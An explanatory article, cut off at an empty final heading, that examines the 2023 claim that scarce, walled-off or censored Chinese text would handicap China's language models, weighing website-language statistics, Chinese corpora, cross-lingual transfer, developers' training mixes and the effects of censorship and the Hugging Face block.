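# The 2023 claim that scarce and censored Chinese data would hold back China's language models

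## What analysts said about Chinese data in 2023

The data-scarcity claim is that Chinese companies have too little usable Chinese text to train on, which puts their language models at a lasting disadvantage to American ones. It spread through English-language writing on US–China competition in the first half of 2023. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese firms led by Baidu, the country's largest search company, were hurrying to announce rivals. Observers asked why China had not produced such a chatbot first, and one answer was a lack of data. The claim was still being made in August 2026, when The Next Web (2026) reported that China was running short of good Chinese text for training.

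### Pretraining and the demand for text

A large language model is an AI system that predicts text. Its makers collect a corpus, a very large body of text, and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words (in Chinese, often one or two characters). Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then works through the corpus. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program checks which token really does come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes a little more probable. The quantity to minimise is the average penalty over all N tokens:

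loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Grammar, facts and the usual course of an argument all help predict the right token, so a model learns a good deal of each. Later stages of training turn the pretrained model into a chatbot, but most of its knowledge comes from the pretraining corpus.

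Language models learn by predicting text, so nobody has to label their training data. That made the open web the obvious source, often through Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Many people in the field also believed in 2023 that performance rose fairly predictably with the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power used in training, and that a large model trained on too little text did not make full use of its size. It seemed to follow that models would be weaker in a language with less text on the web. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), of Tsinghua University and the company OpenCSG, still wrote that a scarcity of high-quality Chinese data sets often limited Chinese models, though they had some reason to put the problem strongly because they were introducing a new Chinese corpus.

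### The earlier belief in a Chinese data advantage

Five years earlier, the common opinion had been that data gave China an advantage. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI had passed from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with a lot of data would beat brilliant researchers with less. His slogan was that data is the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia. Fortune's review (2018) summed up China's data advantage as "overwhelming". According to The Wire China, US senators read the book before it came out.

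At an event that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said that a Chinese internet company had perhaps three to four times as many users as its American equivalent. He said each user also produced three to four times as much data, because people in China paid, shopped, ordered food and hired bicycles by phone. By his estimate, this gave the Chinese company roughly ten times the data overall. *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne, 2020) quotes the book's list of such data, which runs from users' location at every second of the day to where they buy their beer.

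This argument was reasonable for the AI of 2018. Lee described deep learning, the technique behind most of that decade's progress, as a way to use a huge amount of data on one narrow task with a measurable goal, such as predicting loan defaults or recognising faces. A lender with ten times the repayment histories can expect better predictions of default. But a payment record consists of amounts, times and merchants. A system trained to predict the next entry learns how people shop, but its data contains no sentences, explanations or proofs. Surveillance images are limited in the same way, because labelled faces only teach a system to match faces. People also write on their phones, and WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, holds an enormous amount of that writing. Whether a model developer could get access to it became one of the questions of 2023.

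Lee made clear in the talk that the forecast assumed no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, and conceded that the United States would probably lead if one came. ChatGPT looks very much like the kind of breakthrough Lee had in mind. By May 2023, Roach (2023), an economist who had hosted Lee in a class at Yale, was arguing the opposite of Lee's thesis, on the ground that language models work best with a free flow of ideas.

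### January to April 2023

The first well-known statement of the new worry came in January, when the American economist Tyler Cowen published *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?* on the blog Marginal Revolution ("LLM" is short for large language model). Cowen asked which texts Chinese developers would use. They could perhaps exclude the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but he asked whether they would also exclude Chinese history more broadly, Japanese accounts of the war with Japan, or John Stuart Mill on free speech. He also raised a possibility that counted against the worry, that Chinese models would in effect learn most of what they know from English.

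The post's one real argument is that language models make the stock of old text matter to censors again, along with the flow of new text. A censor of news could control only what came out each day and leave old books in the library, where few people would read them. But a language model produces new text from the statistics of old text. Cowen did not estimate how much Chinese text there was or how much of it censors had removed, and he made no prediction.

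In February, journalists listing the obstacles China faced did not always include scarce text. Matsakis (2023), in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, named five for the news site Semafor: content moderation, regulation, US export controls on chips, the emigration of researchers and a research culture tied to profit. Data was not among them. *China Chases Chatbots*, an item in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, did include data, saying that the internet has far less Chinese text than English. It ended by noting that a large enough model can apply what it learns to languages with little training text.

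In the South China Morning Post, Jiang and Feng's *ChatGPT has grabbed headlines but developing a Chinese competitor will face censorship* linked censorship to data more directly. The full story, which Communications Today reprinted as *Can China develop a ChatGPT rival?*, states that China's restrictions on online discussion limit the data sets available for training. Jiang and Feng also spoke to Xu Liang, whose start-up had just launched a Chinese chatbot called ChatYuan. Xu estimated that ChatYuan met up to 70 per cent of users' requirements and ChatGPT 90 per cent. That gap is poor evidence about data, because ChatYuan used models of a little over 10 billion parameters, against 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, and size alone might account for the difference.

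Two items published on 21 February gave the claim its usual form. In the Financial Times, *Limited data sets a hurdle as China plays catch-up to ChatGPT* (McMorrow, Liu, Olcott and colleagues, 2023) reported that Ernie, the model behind Baidu's forthcoming chatbot, was comparable in size to GPT-3, with 260 billion parameters, but that Baidu had trained it on a much smaller data set. The article's central passage attributes the claim to unnamed analysts, who saw the lack of high-quality Chinese text, online and elsewhere, as a barrier to training. OpenAI, by contrast, had trained its models on hundreds of thousands of English academic papers, news articles, books and social media posts. The linguistics blog Language Log soon reproduced the passage in *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*.

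As an example, the reporters cited Plato, an earlier Baidu chatbot that, according to analysts, could not give the birth date of Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma. This is a strange example of scarcity, because the birth date of such a famous businessman was hardly missing from the Chinese web. The failure probably had more to do with the chatbot. The reporters also noted that Baidu had trained Ernie partly on English text from Wikipedia and Reddit, so the company was already looking beyond Chinese sources.

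The other item was Zhang (2023), in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, an issue of ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its argument about Chinese data, which people have since cited as ChinaTalk's own, is translated from an article by Xiao Fang, a reporter at the Chinese business outlet Jiemian. Xiao's article had attracted a lot of attention in China the week before.

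Xiao blamed China's position on meagre training material and ruinous competition among internet companies, and thought the competition had helped cause the shortage of material. Companies such as Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, judged content by whether it killed time and brought in revenue, and did not bother to put more books and literature online. Each platform also closed itself off to keep its users, and so became a data silo. Xiao complained that even model contracts and office documents sat behind paywalls, and doubted that a Chinese ChatGPT could learn to help with emails under those conditions. Xiao also said that Baidu's Plato behaved like an internet troll, and endorsed the joke that Baidu had trained it on comments from Weibo, a Chinese social network.

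Xiao cited figures that a Peking University professor had given at a media event. As of 2021, English accounted for 60.4 per cent of the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for 1.4 per cent, although the two languages had comparable numbers of internet users. Xiao took this as confirmation that Chinese content was poor in quality. But a count of websites does not measure quality, and it is at most a rough measure of quantity because sites vary widely in size.

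Schneider, the newsletter's editor, added asides in square brackets. One, after the passage on silos and paywalls, read "so much for China's 'data advantage'", mocking the belief in abundant Chinese data that Lee had made popular. A paragraph later, after the passage on poor quality, Schneider doubted part of the newer claim that Chinese data was scarce. Schneider wondered how far the general standard of discussion and thinking in a language would show in the quality of its models, and had a hunch that things would not work out that way.

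The same issue of ChinaTalk also contained some evidence for the doubt. On 16 February, a false government notice circulated in Hangzhou, announcing the end of the city's licence-plate restrictions on driving. ChatGPT had written it in official Chinese good enough to fool residents, so an American company had evidently found enough Chinese text to train a model to do this.

The claim spread quickly, and the Language Log post made it stronger. After quoting both items of 21 February, the post added that training material for China's rivals to ChatGPT was "severely limited" because the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, shut out most of the web. Its author did not expect this to change while the Communist Party governed. The inference is weak, and the post quotes a counter-example, the line about Ernie's English data from Wikipedia and Reddit. A reader pointed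 out in the comments that if anyone in China could get past the firewall, or get permission to, it was the technology companies.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, supported the claim in February. "There are simply fewer high quality texts out there to train from," he said in a remark The China Project published the next month in *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*. Ding said that Chinese researchers had also raised the point, and gave academic literature as the main example, since much of the best of it is in English. In the same article, Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo repeated the older view that the vast amount of data available in China was an advantage.

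A few weeks later, the same outlet's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* called the shortage of good training data one of the main problems for Chinese models. It argued that nothing like Common Crawl would be feasible in China, where most data sits inside separate apps, and repeated the professor's figures of 60.4 and 1.4 per cent from Jiemian. By April, at least three English-language publications had published these figures, which one speaker had given at a media event, and none had checked what they measured.

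### The Economist in May

The Economist published the most complete version of the claim in *Just how good can China get at generative AI?* (2023). According to excerpts in Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence*, the article ran in the 13 May issue under the print title "Model Socialists". It put China two or three years behind America in building foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath chatbots, and gave three reasons: data, hardware and expertise.

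The Economist acknowledged that an autocracy can gather plenty of data, and that China's government had given surveillance records to firms such as SenseTime and Megvii, which used them to build excellent face recognition. Language models, however, learn from the web, and W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites, found that 56 per cent of sites were in English and 1.5 per cent in Chinese. Yiqin Fu of Stanford University added that people in China use the internet mainly through large mobile apps such as WeChat and Weibo. Search engines do not index much of the content in these "walled gardens", and model developers have trouble collecting it. Fortune (2021) had already described Baidu's search engine as reaching only a small fraction of what people in China published online, and had cited a Bloomberg report that Beijing would make Tencent and ByteDance open their platforms.

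The Economist attributed part of the lag to hardware, citing the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study the article drew on, found that more than half of the 26 Chinese models it examined depended on processors from the American company Nvidia. The article also cited expertise, observing that much of the world's talent, including Chinese talent, was working in America and that fewer people were moving between the two countries than before. It did not say how much of the lag each reason explained.

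Only one piece of evidence tied data to the performance of an actual model, and The Economist offered it as a guess. It wrote that a lack of data "may explain" why Wu Dao 2.0, a very large model that the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled in 2021, had made so little impression. A simpler explanation was that outsiders could not try the model. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding recalled that the academy had released no paper on Wu Dao 2.0 and had given the public no way to use it. Ding also explained China's lag without mentioning scarce text, saying that American labs such as OpenAI had more freedom from commercial targets. Ding had also found nothing in the 26 Chinese models like the use of human feedback that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

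The Economist doubted that the shortage would hold China back for long. Beijing's city government had promised developers 15,880 data sets from 115 public bodies, and the central government had signalled that it wanted the walled gardens opened. Models also seemed able to apply what they learned in one language to another. OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, did remarkably well in Chinese despite having seen little of it, and Baidu had trained Ernie on plenty of English. A second version of the article, *Just how good can China get at AI?* (2023), introduced this last point with "Most important". Both versions concluded that neither country was likely to build an unbridgeable lead in models. People who later quoted the 56 and 1.5 per cent as a forecast of Chinese failure left out the article's reasons for doubting that outcome.

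### Four versions of the claim

These writers were making at least four different claims, often in the same paragraph, and each would need different evidence and has a different remedy. If there is too little Chinese text, a developer can add English. If the text is locked in apps, outsiders cannot get it but the companies that own the apps may be able to use it, so Tencent should suffer less than a start-up. If the text is poor, developers can filter it better, though this leaves them with less of it. If the text is censored, the effect depends largely on whether the censor's deletions remove text from the training corpus or companies only stop the finished model from giving certain answers.

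| Version | Who put it forward | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | The Economist; *China Chases Chatbots* | As a present cause of the lag; both gave reasons why it might not matter for long |
| Text locked in apps | Xiao Fang, in Zhang's translation; Yiqin Fu, through The Economist; The China Project | Plainly, as a description of the Chinese internet; nobody measured how much text was out of reach |
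| Poor text | Xiao Fang; the analysts in McMorrow and colleagues; Ding, in The China Project | Xiao bluntly; the analysts at second hand; Ding flatly, but dropped from the June account of the lag; Schneider doubtful |
| Censored text | Cowen; Jiang and Feng; Language Log | Cowen as a question; Jiang and Feng in one sentence; Language Log without reservation |

The least supported part of the claim in 2023 was that the handicap would be "lasting". Xiao Fang was angry about a decade of commercial decisions, which companies could in principle reverse, and The Economist expected the shortage to ease. Only the Language Log post attributed the handicap to something its author thought permanent for practical purposes, and the post relied on the mistaken assumption that a firewall built to stop Chinese readers would also stop Baidu.

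## How scarce Chinese text was, and whether Chinese models needed it

The data-scarcity claim assumes that usable Chinese text was scarce and that Chinese models depend on Chinese text. Most writers in 2023 supported the first assumption by citing the percentage of websites in Chinese. Few examined the second, although The Economist did.

### What the percentages counted

The percentages that ChinaTalk and The Economist printed almost certainly came from the same survey. The Economist named W3Techs as its source, and the Peking University professor's figures match the entries for 1 January 2021 in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

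W3Techs samples popular websites. According to *English@Web*, a critique by OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, it used a list of 10 million sites until 2022 and has since used a list of the million most visited. A program looks at each site's home page and assigns one language to the whole site, whatever its size. W3Techs does not count text inside apps. OBDILCI adds that the method tends to label multilingual sites as English.

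OBDILCI publishes rival figures, so it has a stake in the argument, but W3Techs' own table also gives reason to doubt its figures. The German share fell from 6.0 per cent in 2019 to 2.0 per cent in 2022 and was back at 5.9 per cent by 2026. Swings like this probably come from changes in the sample rather than in the web itself. The sample may also miss much of mainland China. W3Techs' *Distribution of web hosting providers among websites that use Chinese* (2026) lists the Israeli website builder Wix as the most common host in March 2026, with 17.6 per cent of the sites counted as Chinese. Alibaba had 10.8 per cent and Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, 7.6 per cent.

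OBDILCI also argues that the Chinese figure is implausible because Chinese speakers made up 17.4 per cent of internet users in 2024, and it says that most languages' share of content is between half and twice their share of users. That argument is weaker for Chinese than for other languages, because people who write inside WeChat count as users but don't add web pages. However, the web-data company Dataprovider also found a much higher share in a different count, *What languages does the web speak?*, which reported about 10 per cent of all websites as Chinese and 51 per cent as English.

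Common Crawl's statistics are closer to what a model developer needs, because they count pages. A program detects up to three languages on each HTML page, but the published table uses only the main one (Common Crawl, 2024). Takase and Honda (2026) made their own check in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* by sampling 100,000 Common Crawl documents longer than 1,000 characters. Text volume after cleaning is a better measure still, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported it in *CulturaX* for a corpus they built from Common Crawl pages in 167 languages.

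| Source | Unit | English | Chinese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, February 2026 | Popular websites | 49.6% | 1.1% | 45 to 1 |
| *What languages does the web speak?* | Websites | 51% | about 10% | 5 to 1 |
| Common Crawl, 2025 | Web pages | 43.2% | 5.2% | 8 to 1 |
| Takase and Honda | Longer web documents | 43.0% | 4.1% | 10 to 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Tokens after cleaning | 45.1% | 3.6% | 13 to 1 |

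The choice of measure changes the apparent shortage by a factor of about nine. The Common Crawl figures in the table come from Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, an excerpt from a 2025 essay that defends the data-scarcity claim. The essay gives the W3Techs shares in the next sentence without remarking on the difference. Chinese text was scarcer than English on the open web, but the 2023 articles relied on the measure that made it look scarcest. Even the Common Crawl ratio probably overstates the problem for a company like Baidu, which has crawled the Chinese web itself for two decades.

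### A shrinking web and growing corpora

The number of Chinese websites fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023, according to the Chinese internet regulator's count, cited by Yuan (2024) in *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'*. That is a fall of 26 per cent, though the column says more than one-third. Yuan also searched Baidu for pages from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and found none about Alibaba's Jack Ma and three about Tencent's Pony Ma. Old pages disappeared partly because of the cost of keeping them online and pressure from censors. China's Supreme People's Court also posted fewer rulings, down from 23 million in 2020 to 3 million in 2023, according to the essay in Hot Air.

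A page that has disappeared from the web may still be in a training corpus, because Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008 and developers can use every past crawl. The losses Yuan describes are therefore most serious for the years before 2008 and for material that people now publish only in apps.

Open Chinese corpora grew while the number of sites fell. Nguyen and colleagues counted 218.6 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, with 227 billion tokens. (A later analysis, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, found 189.5 million.) *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 such collections. One of them, MAP-CC, had about 800 billion Chinese tokens in 2024. The Simplified Chinese part of HPLT 3.0, a European release of 2025, has 2.97 trillion tokens in 2.21 billion documents, 13 times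 as many tokens as CulturaX had two years earlier. Much of the difference must come from collection effort, since HPLT's builders drew on web archives that go back to 2012.

Chinese researchers also distinguished between text that exists and text that has been prepared for training. In *Chinese Tiny LLM*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2024) described an "immense volume" of data on the Chinese internet but few data sets fit for pretraining. In *CCI3.0-HQ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem partly to Chinese being underrepresented on the web and partly to how few people had worked on filters for it. They also noted that demand for pretraining data had passed 10 trillion tokens. No open Chinese corpus comes near that figure, so a developer training a leading model on open Chinese text alone would have run short.

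### How bad the text was

Zhang and colleagues sampled the Chinese text in one Common Crawl archive for each year from 2021 to 2026. They used a program to find the character strings that recurred most often, then used a model with web search results to sort the strings into ordinary content and "pollution", mainly pornography, gambling and video spam. Pollution made up 62.9 per cent in 2023, 34.8 per cent in 2024 and 79.5 per cent in 2026.

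Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens of three or more Chinese characters, so these percentages do not mean that four-fifths of Chinese web text is spam. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so an ordinary essay adds few of the longer tokens, while a spam page that repeats a long phrase adds many. The researchers also warn that their method does not carry over to English, so the study cannot show that the Chinese web is dirtier than the English one.

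Their results for finished corpora are more useful to a developer. Nguyen and colleagues built CulturaX by merging and cleaning two older collections, mC4 and OSCAR. By the same measure, pollution in the Chinese text was 25.4 per cent for mC4 and 83.4 per cent for the OSCAR release that Zhang and colleagues tested, but only 3.4 per cent for CulturaX. Five corpora that Chinese teams had curated were all below 1 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues discarded 50.8 per cent of their Chinese documents during cleaning, which is within the range for English (44.0 per cent), German (51.3 per cent) and Japanese (55.1 per cent).

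OpenAI also had a problem with dirty Chinese text. After it released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers found that many of the longest Chinese tokens in the model's vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites.

### Who is outside the walled gardens

The claim that much Chinese writing is inside apps is well founded. McGregor's 2021 article in Fortune reported that 360 million people had read articles on WeChat's public accounts in the previous year, and that none of those articles appeared in a Baidu search. It was unclear whether WeChat or Baidu was to blame, since Baidu also had a reputation for favouring its own pages.

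Baidu has its own online encyclopedia and question-and-answer service, but very little of their text reached the open corpora. The analysis of state media in CulturaX implies that Baidu's pages made up only about 0.1 per cent, or roughly 145,000, of the 141 million Chinese documents whose web addresses the analysts could check. Estimates of the supply of Chinese text based on open corpora therefore leave out most of this material.

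The companies that own the largest closed platforms also build language models. Tencent has WeChat and the Hunyuan models, ByteDance has the news app Toutiao, the video app Douyin and the Doubao models, and Baidu has Ernie. The essay in Hot Air describes Tencent and ByteDance as reluctant to share data with third parties, which hurts start-ups and foreign companies but leaves the two companies with text that nobody else has.

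It is hard to establish whether Tencent and ByteDance train their models on text from their own platforms. Tencent's 2024 report on its Hunyuan-Large model gives a total of 7 trillion training tokens, about 1.5 trillion of them generated by other models, but does not identify WeChat as a source. ByteDance has not published a list of sources for its main models. "WeChat data" could also mean very different amounts of text, depending on whether it includes private messages, which raise legal problems that public articles do not.

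Competition among Chinese companies gives better evidence that the text inside closed platforms such as WeChat was not decisive. If it were, the companies that own those platforms should have built the best Chinese models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and owns no social network, produced the Chinese model that drew the most attention in early 2025. That February, Tencent began testing it in WeChat's own search. DeepSeek may have had other advantages, but it clearly managed to compete without a closed platform of its own.

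### Cross-lingual transfer

The second premise fails to the extent that a model can use in one language what it learned from text in another. This cross-lingual transfer is possible because a model has a single set of parameters for all its languages. Suppose a model has learned to calculate discounts from English pages. If its corpus also contains enough Chinese to link the Chinese words for price and discount with the English ones, the model can answer a Chinese question about a sale without a second full set of arithmetic lessons in Chinese. Translated documents strengthen these links, and *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Chinese company Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, describes adding collections of such documents for this purpose.

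In the GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, OpenAI gave results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, which it had machine-translated into other languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5 per cent in English and 80.1 per cent in Mandarin, above the 70.1 per cent that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in English. OpenAI did not disclose how much Chinese text it had used, and a translated American test reveals little about a model's knowledge of Chinese law or literature. Still, the Mandarin score is good evidence against the idea that a model needs as much Chinese text as English.

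Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, said that the company had used almost only English in the later stage of training that teaches its models to follow instructions, but that the models also followed instructions in other languages. He added that nobody yet knew why. ChinaTalk had already reprinted his remark in its February 2023 issue.

Takase and Honda give more recent figures, from a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 solved 96.0 per cent of the problems in English and 84.8 per cent in Chinese. A similarly sized version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 solved 95.6 per cent in English and 89.6 per cent in Chinese. Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese made up about 3 per cent of Gemma's training text and 23 per cent of Qwen's. Qwen, with seven times the share of Chinese text, led by about five points in Chinese,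 and most of that lead disappeared when Gemma worked through the Chinese problems in English.

Transfer between languages is weaker for local knowledge. Takase and Honda tested this with Japanese, which had enough models to compare. Scores on general tests in Japanese rose with the total amount of training in any language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, got 52.0 per cent on one set of questions about Japan, while a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion got 26.8. The larger model scored higher on mathematics in Japanese, with 76.0 to 60.4. These relationships were loose because different companies had built the models in different ways. If the pattern holds for Chinese, a lack of Chinese text would weaken a model's knowledge of China much more than its mathematics or programming,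 which would give American companies more reason to worry than Chinese ones.

### What Chinese developers trained on

Chinese developers trained their models on English text as well as Chinese, rather than wait for the Chinese data problem to be solved. Tsinghua University and its spin-off Zhipu released GLM-130B in 2022, before ChatGPT, after training it on about 200 billion tokens each of Chinese and English. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers from the same two institutions trained models on four English tokens for every Chinese one.

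DeepSeek went the other way with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Its corpus had 8.1 trillion tokens, with about 12 per cent more Chinese than English. If E is the number of English tokens and the corpus contained nothing else, then

E + 1.12E = 8.1 trillion, so E ≈ 3.8 trillion and Chinese ≈ 4.3 trillion

Any other content would lower both numbers, so 4.3 trillion is the most Chinese text DeepSeek could have used. Even if the true figure was much lower, DeepSeek, which had no platform of its own, had probably collected several times as much Chinese text as any open corpus then offered.

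Later reports from the leading developers are less informative. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot gave totals but not the split between Chinese and English: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 36 trillion in 119 languages and dialects for Qwen 3 in 2025, and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 the same year. Zhipu wrote only that most of GLM-4.5's training documents were English and Chinese web pages. The Ling 2.0 report gives a combined share of 4 per cent for all other languages.

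Takase and Honda estimated the missing shares by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages. To check the method, they applied it to Llama 2, whose language mix Meta had published, and got the languages in roughly the right order. That check supports the ranking more than the exact percentages. For Qwen, they used small versions.

| Model | Basis | English | Chinese |
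|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (2022) | Developer | about 50% | about 50% |
| Tsinghua and Zhipu research models (2024) | Developer | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | Developer | at most 47% | at most 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | Estimate by Takase and Honda | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | Estimate by Takase and Honda | 73.4% | 22.8% |

Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Bureau, said at a press conference in August 2025 that most domestic models were now trained on data that was more than 60 per cent Chinese, and some on as much as 80 per cent, TechNode (2025) reported. None of the models in the table reaches 60 per cent. Liu may have meant the hundreds of smaller models that Chinese companies have registered, or later stages of training, but did not name any models or explain how the percentages were calculated. Liu's bureau also promotes Chinese data sets. The 400 petabytes of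 "high-quality datasets" announced at the same press conference are about 40 times the size of Common Crawl's whole archive, so they cannot be mostly text.

Tests of finished models fit the estimates better than Liu's statement. Wen-Yi, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, compared six Chinese models with four Western ones, all of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two groups' performance across languages had a correlation of 0.93, and the Chinese models stood out only in Mandarin. Some of the Chinese models could not identify Uyghur or Kazakh, both spoken in China, but were good at French and German. Companies that relied mainly on Chinese sources would be unlikely to produce models with these results, which suggests that both groups were trained on much the same international web text and that the Chinese companies added more Mandarin.

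### Whether substitutes hid a shortage

A defender of the data-scarcity claim can argue that the shortage was real and that Chinese companies succeeded because they found substitutes for Chinese text. These substitutes are English text, synthetic text and the outputs of American models. English text is the largest, and the mix of languages in the training data supports that part of the argument.

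Chinese developers commonly train models on synthetic text. Alibaba reported that older Qwen models had written textbooks, questions and code for Qwen 3, and had helped extract text from PDF files. Moonshot had a model rephrase good passages so that Kimi K2 could learn from them more than once. The synthetic Chinese textbooks in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, released by Yu and colleagues in 2025, were plainly meant to make up for missing Chinese material. Yu's team reported better scores for small models on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. But American developers also train on synthetic text, despite having far more English text available, so its use in China does not prove a shortage of Chinese text.

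The evidence that Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models comes mostly from their competitors. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied in a Nature paper that September that it had pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately used synthetic data. It said that some of the pages did contain answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

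Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text for pretraining. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, they would total 160 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the corpus for Kimi K2. They could matter much more in later training, where a few good examples of reasoning or programming can have a large effect. According to Anthropic, the companies were seeking those skills. If so, the exchanges made up more for a lack of expertise or computing power than for a lack of Chinese text.

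No developer has published a direct test of the defenders' reply, which would require training the same large model twice, once with the substitutes and once with an equal amount of good Chinese text.

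## Censorship of training data and censorship of answers

Censorship can affect a language model in four ways, though writers who blamed it for China's position in 2023 often treated it as a single obstacle. The firewall may block developers' access to foreign data. Censors may have deleted some of the Chinese text that developers collect, and people may have written some of the rest in coded language to get past them. The law may forbid developers to train on some of the text they have. Finally, companies must stop a finished model from giving forbidden answers, but this output control need not change the pretraining corpus.

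Censoring a model's training data or its answers could make it less capable, meaning worse at tasks such as mathematics, programming or summarising a contract. It could also make the model less truthful about politics. The data-scarcity claim is about capability. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests may still write excellent code, so its refusal supports the claim only if the same censorship also damages other skills.

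### Deleted and disguised Chinese text

Stephen Roach made the broadest argument in May 2023, in the South China Morning Post's *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*. He wrote that information is the raw fuel of large language models and that state censorship leaves China with small language models. He conceded that nobody could measure the effect precisely, and as an approximation used the score for limits on content in Freedom House's 2022 survey of internet freedom, where China received 2 points out of 35, against an average of 20. But the survey rates things like blocked websites and legal restrictions, not the amount of text that remains, so a country could score 2 and still publish an enormous amount about chemistry, cooking and programming.

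Roach also cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ChatGPT gave far more false information in Chinese than in English. But ChatGPT is American, so if unreliable Chinese text was the cause, it was a problem for OpenAI too.

In November 2023 Kevin Xu, a newsletter writer who had led international expansion at the code-sharing platform GitHub, predicted that Chinese generative AI would trail the best American technology by two to four years "for a long time, if not forever". Xu gave three causes: the blocking of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models and data sets; the evasive way people write on the Chinese internet; and the burden of registering models with the government. Xu left US chip restrictions out of the argument, while accepting that they also held China back. Xu did not explain in the article why the three causes would produce a lag of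 two to four years.

The point about evasive writing is the most original of the three. Chinese users often replace a sensitive word with a similar-sounding one or an obscure joke, which teaches a model associations that make sense only to people who know the code. Xu added that even a team that worked out the codes could not let its product use them. Xu did not estimate how much Chinese text is like this, but the share is probably small, because people have no reason to disguise ordinary text such as recipes and product reviews. When Zhang and colleagues looked for pollution in Chinese web text, they found mainly ordinary spam.

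Deletion probably does more harm, but mostly to political knowledge. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) point out that decades of censorship have left some kinds of information, such as posts about protests, largely absent from Chinese text online. A model trained only on that text would have little information about Chinese protests, but there is no obvious reason it would be worse at algebra. Chinese developers also train on English text, which covers many of the missing events.

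### The block on Hugging Face

Chinese users reported trouble reaching Hugging Face in May 2023. L-Squared wrote in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an anonymous article for ChinaTalk, that the site had been unavailable since at least 12 September without a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the firewall. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* that the company acknowledged the problem on 20 October and said it could do little against government regulations.

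The authorities gave no reason. L-Squared thought the likely cause was that the site offered models that did not comply with China's new AI rules. Kevin Xu blamed the site's data sets, reasoning that China mostly tolerated GitHub, which hosts mainly code. He cited, for example, TruthfulQA, a popular data set that treats "All Chinese people speak Mandarin" as a false answer. A censor might object to that, but losing TruthfulQA would deprive a developer of almost no training text, because it is a test of about 800 questions for checking whether models repeat common misconceptions.

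The block on Hugging Face upset Chinese programmers. One engineer in Beijing called it "self-castration", spent weeks contacting government offices and told the national cybersecurity emergency centre that training models had become almost impossible. Chinese alternatives offered much less. L-Squared found about 200 results for Meta's Llama models on the Chinese platform Gitee, against more than 9,000 on Hugging Face.

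The block the engineer complained about did not cut the main developers off from foreign data. Researchers at companies and universities tended to have legal access to VPNs, L-Squared noted, so the block hurt individual programmers and beginners most. By June 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were all on Hugging Face, according to Lingua Sinica. The block may still have done harm that is difficult to see, because it made work harder for people entering the field.

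### Legal duties on training data

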